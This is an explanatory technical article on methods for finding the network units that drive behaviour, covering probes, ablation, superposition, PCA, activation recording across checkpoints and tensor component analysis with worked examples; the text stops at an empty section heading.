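# Decomposing neural network activations across tasks and training stages to find the units that drive behaviour

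## Activations, units and what it means to drive a behaviour

Decomposing a neural network's activations means recording the numbers the network computes as it runs and breaking that record into a few simpler patterns. Researchers do this to find out which parts of a trained network produce a given behaviour and how those parts formed during training. Some of the methods come from neuroscience, where experimenters face a similar problem with recordings of living neurons. Others come from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what trained networks have learned and how they compute it.

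### What there is to record

A network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the neurons that feed it by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In the small networks that Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used to study family relationships, neuron $j$ computes

$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}},$$

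so its output always lies between 0 and 1. Many later networks use a simpler function, the ReLU, which lets a positive sum through and replaces a negative one with zero. Either way, the number that comes out is the neuron's **activation** for that input at that moment. Training changes the weights. Once training stops the weights stay put, and only the activations vary from one input to the next.

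A layer of $d$ neurons therefore yields $d$ numbers at each moment. These numbers form a vector $h$, which we can picture as a point in a $d$-dimensional space called the activation space. If a network with 70 neurons in its main layer reads a sentence word by word, that layer produces 70 numbers per word, and the sentence traces a path through a 70-dimensional space.

A **unit** here is any candidate working part of the network, such as a single neuron or an attention head, the component of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that moves information between positions in a text. A unit can also be a direction in activation space, which assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. If the weights form a vector $\phi$ of length one, the direction's activation is $\phi^\top h$, the weighted sum of the neurons' activations $h$. For example, if two neurons have activations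 1 and 2, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has activation 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. A single neuron is the direction that gives that neuron a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Several directions together span a subspace, which can also serve as a unit.

Whether single neurons deserve special attention depends on the layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains this with the idea of a privileged basis. Where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the neuron axes matter to the computation, and a single neuron may well represent something. The residual stream of a transformer, the running total to which every layer adds its output, has no such operation. Its neuron axes are therefore no more special than any other set of axes, and there is little reason to expect meaning to line up with them.

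Each recording of activations is made at a particular checkpoint and under a particular task condition. A **checkpoint** is a saved copy of the network at one point in its training. If the developers save checkpoints throughout training, an experimenter can run the same inputs through each one to see how the activations changed as the network learned. A **task condition** is a set of inputs together with the behaviour that the experimenter scores on them. For example, sentences with a singular subject and sentences with a plural one are two task conditions, as are balancing a pole and swinging it up.

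In these terms, the question is which parts of the network cause a learned behaviour, and when in training they began to cause it.

### Active, informative, causal

People often say that a unit "is involved in" a behaviour, and the phrase covers three claims that need different evidence.

In the weakest sense, a unit drives a behaviour if it is active while the behaviour happens. This alone means little, because a neuron that outputs 0.9 on every input is active during every behaviour, so its activity doesn't distinguish one from another.

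A unit is informative if its activation helps an observer predict some property of the input or the output. An inactive unit can be as informative as an active one. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from recorded activations. But a successful probe shows only that the property can be predicted from the activations, and Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use that information. It may be left over from earlier processing. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise, so careful studies also train the probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones.

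The claim that a unit drives a behaviour is causal. It means that changing the unit's activation during a run changes the behaviour. Only an intervention can support this claim. The simplest is ablation, which means removing the unit and measuring how the behaviour changes.

*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) gives an early and fairly clear example of the gap between the last two claims. Elman trained a network to predict the next word of artificial sentences. In a sentence such as "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the earlier clauses do not affect what may come next, so the network could have treated each new clause as a copy of the last. Its activations nevertheless differed from one clause to the next, and an observer could tell from them how deep in the sentence the network was, although the task did not require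 this information.

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three classic control problems: swinging up a pole on a moving cart, swinging up a pendulum, and keeping a pole on a cart balanced. They recorded every neuron at every time step, measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with the agent's control signal, and then clamped blocks of neighbouring neurons to zero. Clamping a block of 120 of the 400 neurons in the first layer had no effect on the pole-balancing agent, wherever the block lay. In the swing-up tasks, most blocks of that size lowered the score, but a few raised it. Strong correlation did not reliably accompany good control either, so a correlation map would have been a poor guide to what these agents needed. Among the ablated versions of the cart-and-pole swing-up agent, the better performers tended to have neurons whose correlations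 with the action were less distinct, while the pendulum agent showed the opposite relation.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, draw finer distinctions of the same kind. They sort claims about a feature, a property that the network represents, into six levels. The first level requires that the activations carry some trace of the feature. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes the behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed, and the sixth requires that the account predicts results it was not fitted to. They warn that meeting one level's requirement does not guarantee meeting those of the levels below it.

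If removing a unit does not change the behaviour, the network may still have been using that unit, because another unit may carry the same information and compensate for the removal.

Establishing when a unit came to drive a behaviour takes still more evidence, as induction heads illustrate. These are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed last time, so given A B C A B, they supply C. Barez and colleagues recount work from 2022 in which these heads formed during a short stretch of training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). In the same stretch, the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing such a head from the finished model can show that the model needs it, but not that the formation of the heads brought the ability about. To test that, the 2022 team altered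 the architecture so that the mechanism could form more easily. Single-layer models, which otherwise never acquire the ability, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. This is much better evidence than the coincidence in time, because the ability changed when the researchers altered its supposed cause.

### Why single neurons are often the wrong place to look

Neural networks more often learn a **distributed representation**, in which a pattern of activity over many neurons stands for each item and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many items. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts this with a local representation, in which each neuron stands for one thing. If networks used local representations, most of the work of finding the units that drive behaviour would reduce to testing neurons one by one.

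Distributed patterns help a network generalise. If a network stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the neurons active for "chimpanzee", the adjustment carries over in part to gorillas without further training, because their pattern shares many of those neurons. But this also means that nobody can point to the place where the network stores the fact about chimpanzees. Hinton and his co-authors still expected some localisation, with separate modules for very different kinds of content and distributed patterns inside each module. If so, a researcher might be able to find the region that handles a kind of content, but not a neuron that stores a particular fact.

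In that chapter, a researcher could still have chosen the patterns. In Hinton's family-relationships paper of the same year, the network learned its own. It received a person and a relationship, each signalled by one active input neuron, and had to output the relative. This input code made every pair of people equally similar, so any similarity between the internal patterns for two people had to come from learning.

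Elman's definition of a distributed representation matters most for analysis. He calls a representation distributed when the dimensions along which the network's states vary in interesting ways are not aligned with individual neurons. This can happen in two ways, which need different remedies.

The milder form is a mismatch of axes. Shi and colleagues use a two-neuron example to show that a neuron's mixed responses can be an accident of the coordinate system. On a graph with neuron 1's activation on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical, two arrows represent the two things the network keeps track of. The arrows are at right angles, but each is 45 degrees from the vertical, one pointing up and to the right and the other up and to the left, so both neurons respond to both things. Setting neuron 1 to zero collapses both arrows onto the vertical axis, where they can't be distinguished,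 so an experimenter who tests neurons would conclude that neuron 1 serves both computations. Yet the computations are entirely separate, and rotating the arrows by 45 degrees gives each its own axis.

In the harder form there are more features than dimensions. Suppose the same sheet has five arrows on it, spaced evenly like the points of a star. No rotation can give each arrow its own axis, because a plane has room for only two axes at right angles. Reading along any one arrow also picks up about 0.31 of each neighbour and −0.81 of each of the two arrows on the far side. Removing an arrow's direction does not help much either, because it flattens the sheet to a line on which the other four features overlap. Researchers call this crowding superposition, and networks can work despite it when few features are present at once.

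An experimenter cannot tell which form is present just from seeing that a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that mixed neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, and they treat superposition in large language models as an unproven hypothesis.

### Principal component analysis

The standard remedy for the first form is much older than the networks. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a collection of recorded activation vectors, subtracts their average, and finds the direction along which the remaining points spread out most. That direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on until the dimensions run out. In algebra, the directions $v_k$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the activations,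 and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Keeping the first $r$ of them approximates every recorded vector as

$$h_i \approx \bar h + \sum_{k=1}^{r} s_{ik}\, v_k, \qquad s_{ik} = v_k^\top (h_i - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average. No other choice of $r$ directions leaves a smaller total squared error.

Elman's network shows what this can achieve. It had a vocabulary of 23 items, 70 neurons in its main layer, and no information about grammar beyond word order. Its predictions showed that it had learned to match verbs to subjects even across an intervening clause. To find out how it kept track, Elman fed it pairs of sentences such as "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", which differ in whether the main subject is singular or plural, and plotted the activations along each principal component. Along the second component, the two paths separated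 at the first word, stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase", and met again after the main verb, when the distinction no longer mattered. The network tracked the subject's number along this direction, without needing a single neuron dedicated to it.

The plot shows that the second component is informative in the sense set out above. The difference lasts exactly as long as the task requires it, which suggests that the predictions depended on that direction, but a plot of recorded states cannot show that they did.

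PCA has other limits. It ranks directions by variance, which is not the same as importance. To display how the network represented nested clauses, Elman used the first and eleventh components. If two features vary equally and independently, as they might in the picture of the turned arrows, every pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well, and PCA cannot identify the right pair. For the five-arrow sheet, it returns two axes, whatever the features are. PCA also needs a flat table, with a row for each moment and a column for each neuron. A recording that spans tasks and checkpoints must be flattened into that table first, so PCA cannot treat training time as a separate dimension.

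### Two lines of work

Neuroscientists have faced that last problem too. When they record the same neurons over many trials while an animal learns, the data form an array with three axes: neurons, time within a trial, and trials. Methods such as tensor component analysis (TCA) factorise this array directly into patterns, each with a group of neurons, a time course within the trial, and a rise or fall over the course of learning. The same calculation works for an artificial network if checkpoints replace trials, and there the experimenter can record every neuron without error and repeat the run at will. Meyes and colleagues similarly argued that artificial networks should be studied empirically, as brains are, including through damage experiments.

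Interpretability researchers spent longer on what to count as a unit. In the history that Barez and colleagues give, work on image networks in 2014 found that some layers detected edges and deeper ones detected more complex patterns. Within two years, others had found single neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in activations, often without testing whether the networks used it. As evidence of mixed neurons grew, researchers turned from neurons to directions. By mid-2024 they were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary that rebuilds each activation vector from a few active entries, a principle studied in sparse coding since the 1990s. The entries need not be at right angles to each other, and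 there can be many more of them than the layer has neurons, so a sparse autoencoder can at least try to recover all five arrows on the sheet, which PCA cannot do.

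## Recording activations across inputs, time, tasks and training

A recording of an artificial network can have more axes than the neuroscientists' three, because the experimenter can run any input through any saved checkpoint. Each axis is called a **mode** of the array. With units, time, inputs and checkpoints as modes, the array consists of the numbers

$$X_{i,t,k,c},$$

where $i$ picks out the unit, $t$ the moment, $k$ the input and $c$ the checkpoint.

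Such arrays grow quickly. Recording one narrow layer of 512 units at 64 token positions, across 1,000 prompts and 20 checkpoints, produces 512 × 64 × 1,000 × 20 = 655,360,000 numbers, or about 2.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units would need 256 times as much storage.

Averaging over the prompts shrinks the example to 655,360 numbers and reduces the effect of quirks in single prompts, but it also hides differences between them. If a direction has activation 1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural, and the prompts are evenly split, its average is 0, the same as for a direction that never responds. Averaging the singular and plural prompts separately keeps this difference and needs only 1.3 million numbers, but it preserves only the distinctions the experimenter thought of beforehand.

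Separate averages also make a task mode possible. The seventeenth prompt of a grammar task does not correspond to the seventeenth prompt of an arithmetic task, so the two tasks' prompts cannot be matched by position along a shared input mode. Averaging over prompts gives each task one block of units by time by checkpoints, and these blocks can be stacked along the task mode. The alternative is to keep every prompt, lay the tasks end to end along the input mode and label each prompt with its task.

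### Choosing units and inputs

Recording single neurons is useful where the computation depends on their axes. In the residual stream, the recorded activations are useful only as data for finding directions in activation space.

A language model's outputs combine the effects of training on its hidden states and on its readout, the matrix that multiplies the last hidden state to give every token a score. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B, an openly released language model. After 1,000 training steps, the model prefers "is" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet", but applying the finished model's readout to the same hidden state yields "are". Someone who recorded only outputs would conclude that the model did not yet represent the plural subject.

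The usual method, described in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is to run a range of unlabelled inputs through the network, collect the hidden activations and look for a few dimensions that summarise them. Comparing checkpoints requires using the same inputs at each one, since otherwise a change in the activations could come from the inputs.

In *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019) built an early array of this kind. They trained a network with three layers of 64 neurons for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) to recognise handwritten digits, and recorded every neuron's response to the same small sample of images throughout training. Their method, Multislice PHATE (M-PHATE), turns the array of epochs by units by inputs into a picture in which each point is one neuron at one epoch. Neurons in different layers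 can be compared by their responses because they all respond to the same images, but not by their weights, since layers can differ in how many inputs they take. The sample came from outside the training data, but the result hardly changed when the team repeated one of its analyses with training images.

Choosing inputs is harder when there are several tasks. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, turn on the spot and hop, in a repeating cycle. One network controlled all three behaviours, and its weights carried over from each phase to the next. To compare the network after different phases, they pooled states from all three behaviours and ran every version on the same sample. If they had recorded each version only during its own behaviour, activations could have differed because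 a hopping robot encounters different states from a walking one. But with a pooled sample, a version trained to hop must respond to some states it would rarely reach, and its activations there may have little to do with how it hops.

### Choosing checkpoints

Networks change unevenly during training, so evenly spaced checkpoints are usually a poor choice. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained probes for seven linguistic tasks on smaller Pythia models and measured the angle between the probes of successive checkpoints. The angle grew until about step 1,000, held steady until about step 10,000 and then shrank, even though the late checkpoints are many more steps apart than the early ones.

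He and colleagues therefore placed 20 of their 32 checkpoints before step 10,000, and fixed the list before fitting anything so that they could not adjust it to suit a result. They found the readout reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. If the 32 checkpoints had been evenly spaced, they would have been about 4,600 steps apart, and that whole period would have fallen between the first and the second.

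The training steps available for recording often depend on which checkpoints the developers saved and released. According to He and colleagues, Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first training stage, and SmolLM3 has one only every 40,000 steps. The checkpoint lists in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) also show that Olmo 3's step count restarts in each of three stages, so a step number alone does not identify a point in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares models from several families at intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens. This spacing gives every family similar coverage but misses the period between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens when induction heads form.

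The computation required also affects how many checkpoints a study uses. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, uses all 154 checkpoints for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters but only 20 for one with 410 million.

Recording more than one training run is also worthwhile, because any single run may be unusual. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, which differed only in their random starting weights and in how the training text was batched. Most runs developed alike, but two of the largest models had sudden jumps in training loss and became outliers. Even ordinary runs differ in timing. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same checkpoints for four runs, although the boundaries between developmental stages fall at slightly different steps in each.

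### Putting inputs on a common clock

The time mode makes sense only if moment $t$ corresponds to the same point in the task for every input. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, meets this condition when trials have a fixed length. For example, if the cue always arrives at step 10, activations at step 10 can be compared across trials.

In *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) used such a network, with 20 units, to classify the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of its neurons. Their array has four modes: epochs, time steps, units and trials. Probes trained on the late time steps improved as the network trained and stayed accurate. Probes trained on the early steps improved until about epoch 50 or 60, then got worse at classifying new trials. Averaging over time steps would have merged these opposite trends into one.

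The same token position can play different roles in different sentences; the third token may be a noun in one and a verb in another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two established ways to match positions across sentences. One is to generate every sentence from a single template, which makes all positions match but restricts the experiment to artificial text. The other is to match only a few positions with known roles, such as the names in a sentence about who gave what to whom.

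A more flexible scheme divides each sentence into labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject span is "war". In another sentence it is "Black Plague", and the analysis treats "war" and "Black Plague" as the same position. To build an activation array, the experimenter could average the activations over a span's tokens or use only the last token's. The labels are an assumption about which positions play the same role, and the network may divide the sentence differently.

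Averaging over all positions avoids this assumption, but it lets positive and negative values cancel. Haklay and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 small, an older language model, by scoring how much each connection mattered for naming the right recipient in sentences like "Ryan gave the pen to". Letting scores at different positions cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while rankings computed in the same way from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. These are importance scores, but activations of opposite sign cancel in the same way.

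A third option is to record only the last token, as Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. In a typical language model, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt. Recording only this token cuts the example array to about 10 million numbers but removes the time mode.

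### Keeping track of units

Each neuron keeps the same index throughout a training run, and M-PHATE relies on this to link each neuron to itself across epochs. The neuron's role may still change. When Gigante and colleagues trained networks on a series of digit tasks, the paths of some neurons crossed in the M-PHATE plot as the task changed, because their responses had changed. Networks whose groups of similar neurons broke up more at these switches tended to end with a higher error over all the tasks. However, most of that pattern comes from the hardest of the three training set-ups, and the pattern is reversed in the easiest one.

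Neurons can't be matched by number across separate runs, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. Researchers instead match neurons by how similarly they respond to the shared inputs.

The Hungarian algorithm matches neurons one-to-one between two runs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Suppose neuron A1 in the first run has similarity 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, both in the second run, while A2 has similarity 0.8 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. Matching the most similar pair first joins A1 to B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm joins A1 to B2 and A2 to B1, for a total of 1.6. It also gives every neuron a partner even when no good one exists, so the similarities need reporting along with the matches.

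Jhunjhunwala and colleagues used this algorithm to find which neurons stay stable as a robot changes behaviour. They grouped neurons with similar responses and measured how much each neuron's responses, and its similarities to other neurons, persisted after a switch. On average, the largest group in each layer changed about 17 percentage points less than the rest. They call this group the robot's "self", but say it is not evidence of consciousness. The separation between this group and the rest was much weaker in networks trained on a single behaviour.

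The matching makes this result harder to interpret. The weights carried over between phases, so the team already knew which neuron was which. After re-matching, the score measures whether some neuron in the next version responds like the original neuron, not whether the original neuron kept its role. Neurons in a large group with similar responses are also easier to match well, which may explain part of the largest group's advantage. The single-behaviour controls cannot rule this out because their largest groups stayed very small.

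The team also tested whether the group matters. Freezing its incoming weights during further training left the robot performing slightly better than freezing those of an equal number of other neurons, and scrambling the group did slightly more harm than scrambling others. These differences were in the expected direction in 92.7% and 91.3% of resampled datasets when compared directly, and in over 99% when the team ranked results within each type of switch. So the group probably helps the robot learn the next behaviour, though the effect is modest.

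Matching single neurons makes less sense when the networks differ in size. Sudakov and colleagues learned maps between the activations of seven language models, in 42 pairings, and found that even a whole layer of one model corresponded to a band of neighbouring layers in the other. Restricting each layer to a single counterpart made the maps worse on every retrieval measure.

### Normalisation

Raw activations can make the wrong units look important. Gigante and colleagues found that most of the variation in their array came from each neuron's bias, a constant that it adds whatever the input. Differences in size mean little either, since a large weight in the next layer can magnify a small activation. They therefore converted each neuron's activations at each epoch to z-scores:

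$$Z_{i,k,c} = \frac{X_{i,k,c} - \bar X_{i,c}}{s_{i,c}},$$

where $\bar X_{i,c}$ and $s_{i,c}$ are the mean and standard deviation of unit $i$ over the inputs at checkpoint $c$.

If one neuron alternates between 10.0 and 10.2 and another between 0 and 1, the first looks far more important in the raw numbers. Once the means are subtracted, the second neuron's values are five times as large as the first's. As z-scores, both alternate between −1 and 1. Z-scoring therefore keeps a few units with large values from dominating the analysis, which is a real danger in language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a handful of dimensions with large means and variances can completely dominate the similarity between word representations, and recommends z-scoring as one remedy. But z-scoring also gives more weight to a neuron whose tiny fluctuations are noise.

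Z-scoring each unit separately at each checkpoint can also erase learning. If a neuron's response to one input grows from 0.1 to 1 over training while its response to the others stays at 0, its z-scores are the same at both checkpoints. Using one mean and one standard deviation per unit across the whole recording preserves this growth. He and colleagues chose a compromise for the readout matrix, where each token has its own row of weights. At each checkpoint they subtracted the average row and divided the whole matrix by a single number, which removes growth common to all tokens but keeps differences between them.

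For ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, dividing each neuron's activations by their maximum may be better than z-scoring, because zero still means the neuron is silent and methods that require non-negative data can still be used.

Dead units, which give the same output for every input, have a standard deviation of zero and therefore no z-score. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues excluded neurons with almost no variation, which partly explains why their stable group was smaller in the second layer. A unit that is dead on the chosen inputs at one checkpoint may become active later in training. Dropping it from the whole array would then discard the change the experimenter is looking for, so it is safer to set its values to zero where it is dead.

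### Unfolding the array into a table

To use PCA or another method that needs a flat table, the experimenter must unfold the array by keeping one mode as the rows and merging the others into the columns. Averaged over prompts, the example array becomes a table with a row for each of the 512 units and 1,280 columns, one for each combination of 64 positions and 20 checkpoints.

All the values are kept, but the method no longer has any record of which columns belong together. For example, it treats position 5 at checkpoint 3 and position 5 at checkpoint 4 as unrelated. Shuffling the columns would not change the patterns PCA finds over the units.

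Xie and colleagues compared several methods on their monkey-reach network after flattening the array into one row for each combination of unit, time step and epoch. PCA mostly showed an overall drift through training and did not clearly separate the training phases. Their own method, which links each unit to itself across time steps and epochs, preserved 62% of each unit's five nearest neighbours at the same moment, against 42% for PCA. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it was built to represent these relationships. The gap was smaller when they followed the same unit across time steps, at 79% against 71%, and another method applied to the flattened array did slightly better than both.

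Unfolding also makes each pattern harder to interpret. In the 512-by-1,280 table, a PCA component has 1,280 separate weights, one for every combination of position and checkpoint. Factorising the array directly gives each component one set of 64 weights for the positions and one set of 20 for the checkpoints.

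## Factorising units, time and training together

**Tensor component analysis** (TCA) factorises such an array without unfolding it. A tensor, in this usage, is just an array with any number of modes. TCA approximates it by a sum of components, and each component has one list of weights, called a **factor**, for each mode. For an array of units, moments and checkpoints, the approximation is

$$x[n,t,k] \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_r[n]\, b_r[t]\, a_r[k],$$

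where $x[n,t,k]$ is the activation of unit $n$ at moment $t$ and checkpoint $k$, and $R$ is the number of components. The unit factor $w_r$ holds one weight per unit, which measures how strongly that unit takes part in component $r$. The time factor $b_r$ traces the component's rise and fall within a trial or a sentence. The training factor $a_r$ gives the component's strength at each checkpoint.

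Each component multiplies its three weights. If a unit has weight 2, a moment has weight 3 and a checkpoint has weight 0.5, the component adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to that unit's activation at that moment and checkpoint. If any of the weights is zero, it adds nothing. Training can therefore scale a component, but it can't change the component's time course or the relative weights of its units. Activations that don't fit this pattern need extra components or a less restrictive model. *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis* (Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic, 2024) developed one such model for brain recordings.

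The method predates its use on neurons. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) traces tensor decompositions to psychometrics and quantum physics, and calls this one the canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition, also known as CANDECOMP/PARAFAC. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Demixed, Low-Dimensional Neural Dynamics across Multiple Timescales*, Williams, Kim and colleagues (2018) applied it to neural recordings under the name TCA, with trials in place of the checkpoints in the formula above.

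An experimenter interested in tasks can average the activations over time and factorise the resulting units × tasks × checkpoints tensor, or keep time as a fourth mode and give each component a fourth factor.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has three units, and an experimenter averages their activations on two tasks at three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Task A (units 1, 2, 3) | Task B (units 1, 2, 3) |
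|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

If we look at the units one at a time, we see that units 1 and 2 each gained 2 on task A and that unit 3 never changed. Unit 2 is the most active on task A at every checkpoint except the first, where it ties with unit 3. It also responds on task B, so its role is hard to describe.

Two components reproduce all 18 numbers exactly:

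| | Unit factor | Task factor | Training factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Component 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

For unit 2 on task A at the last checkpoint, component 1 contributes 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 and component 2 contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, which add up to the recorded value of 3.

Component 1 is what the network learned. Its training factor starts at zero and grows steadily, its task factor is zero for task B, and units 1 and 2 contribute to it equally. Component 2 is present at the first checkpoint, is active on both tasks and does not change during training. Unit 2 belongs to both components, so the factorisation splits its final activation of 3 on task A into 2 that training added and 1 that was already there. Only an intervention can show whether the network needs component 1 to perform task A.

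Flat training factors like component 2's are common because TCA usually fits a component to the neurons' constant offsets unless the experimenter subtracts them first.

### Why the modes pin down the answer

Factorising the same data as a flat table would not give a unique answer. Unfolding the array gives a table with three rows, one for each unit, and six columns, one for each combination of task and checkpoint. The two components above still reproduce this table, but so does another pair. The first pattern in the new pair has unit weights (1, 1.5, 0.5), with strengths 0, 1, 2 over training on task A and zero on task B. The second has unit weights (0, 1, 1), with strengths 1, 0.5, 0 on task A and 1 throughout on task B. At the last checkpoint, for example, the new pair gives 2 × (1, 1.5, 0.5) = (2, 3, 1) for task A, which matches the table.

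This second solution implies a different history, in which the old response fades from task A during training and a new response involving all three units replaces it. The solution fits the flat table perfectly using only non-negative weights, so the table gives no reason to prefer the first solution.

The ambiguity is general. If a table $X$ equals $WP$, where the columns of $W$ are unit patterns and the rows of $P$ are their strengths in each column of the table, then

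$$X = WP = (WF)(F^{-1}P)$$

for any invertible matrix $F$, and each choice of $F$ gives another set of patterns with the same fit. PCA escapes this by demanding perpendicular directions in order of variance. These demands usually single out one answer, but they come from the analyst and not from the network. PCA does happen to recover component 1's unit pattern here, since component 2 is constant and disappears when PCA subtracts the average. Had both components varied, PCA could not have returned both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), because they are not at right angles.

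TCA rules out the alternative because each of a component's strengths must be the product of a task factor and a training factor. The component's strengths over training can therefore differ between tasks only by a scaling factor, so they can't be 1, 0.5, 0 on one task and 1, 1, 1 on another.

Kruskal's condition states when an exact factorisation is guaranteed to be unique. It depends on the k-rank of each mode. To find it, collect the $R$ factors for that mode, one from each component. The k-rank is the largest number $k$ for which every choice of $k$ of these factors is linearly independent, meaning that no factor in the choice is a weighted sum of the others. For three modes, the factorisation is unique if

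$$k_W + k_B + k_A \ge 2R + 2,$$

where $k_W$, $k_B$ and $k_A$ are the k-ranks for the three modes. Unique here means apart from trivial changes. Components have no fixed order, and we can double one factor and halve another without changing their product. By convention, many researchers scale every factor to length one and give each component a separate number for its size.

In the example, $R$ is 2, so the right-hand side is 6. The two factors in each mode are not multiples of each other, so every k-rank is 2. The three k-ranks sum to 6, which satisfies the condition, so the two components are the only pair that fits.

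The k-ranks sum to exactly the minimum the condition requires. If component 1 served task B as strongly as task A, both task factors would be (1, 1), the k-rank of that mode would fall to 1 and the sum to 5. The two tasks would then supply identical data, so the array would be two copies of one units-by-checkpoints table, with the same ambiguity as a flat table. As Tarasov and colleagues note, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some factorisations that fail it are still unique. But in a three-mode array, two components can never be told apart if their factors in even one mode are multiples of each other.

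This matters for studies of training, because two circuits may well strengthen together. If their training factors are proportional, factorising an array of units, tasks and checkpoints can't separate them. Adding time as a fourth mode can help. In the general form of the condition that Tarasov and colleagues give, the k-ranks of $N$ modes must sum to at least $2R + N - 1$, where $R$ is the number of components. For four modes and two components the sum must be at least 7, so k-ranks of 2, 2, 2 and 1 are enough. An experimenter who keeps time as its own mode can therefore separate two circuits that grow together, if they differ in their units, tasks and time courses.

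The guarantee covers exact factorisations, but real activations fit only approximately. With two or more components, a best approximation may not exist. When it doesn't, the fitting procedure tends to produce two almost identical components with opposite signs and growing weights. These components nearly cancel, and the small difference between them keeps improving the fit. Very large weights that cancel are therefore a warning sign that there may be no best approximation.

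### Fitting the factors

To fit a TCA model, we look for the factors that minimise the sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{n,t,k}\Big(x[n,t,k]-\sum_{r} w_r[n]\,b_r[t]\,a_r[k]\Big)^2.$$

Solving for all the factors at once is hard because they multiply one another. If we hold two of the three sets fixed, however, the third enters only linearly, and finding it is ordinary regression. Alternating least squares exploits this:

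1. Choose $R$ and fill the unit, time and training factors with random numbers.
2. Hold the time and training factors fixed and solve for the unit factors by least squares.
3. Hold the unit and training factors fixed and solve for the time factors.
4. Hold the unit and time factors fixed and solve for the training factors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error stops falling noticeably.

In the example, where tasks replace time, suppose that we already have the right unit and task factors and need the training factors. Each checkpoint can be solved separately. Over the six combinations of task and unit, component 1 has the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and component 2 has (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1). At the last checkpoint the data are (2, 3, 1, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying the data by each pattern, entry by entry, and adding up gives 5 and 6. Doing the same for the patterns with themselves and each other gives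 2, 1 and 4. The least-squares equations for the two unknown strengths are therefore

$$2a_1 + a_2 = 5, \qquad a_1 + 4a_2 = 6,$$

with the solution $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, as in the table of factors. However large the array, each of these systems has only $R$ equations.

No step can increase the error, but the procedure may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall. A different random start can lead to a different solution, so researchers run the fit many times and keep the result with the smallest error.

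Non-negative TCA requires every weight to be zero or above. The only change to the procedure is that each regression must find the best non-negative solution. The data should also be non-negative, which suits firing rates and ReLU activations but not z-scores or the residual stream. Components can then only add, so they can't cancel each other and the runaway pairs described above can't occur. The factors are also easier to read, because a weight of zero means that a unit takes no part and there are no negative weights to explain. However, the model can't express suppression directly. If training makes a unit less active on one task, non-negative TCA has to represent the change as an older component that fades.

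### Learning in a small recurrent network

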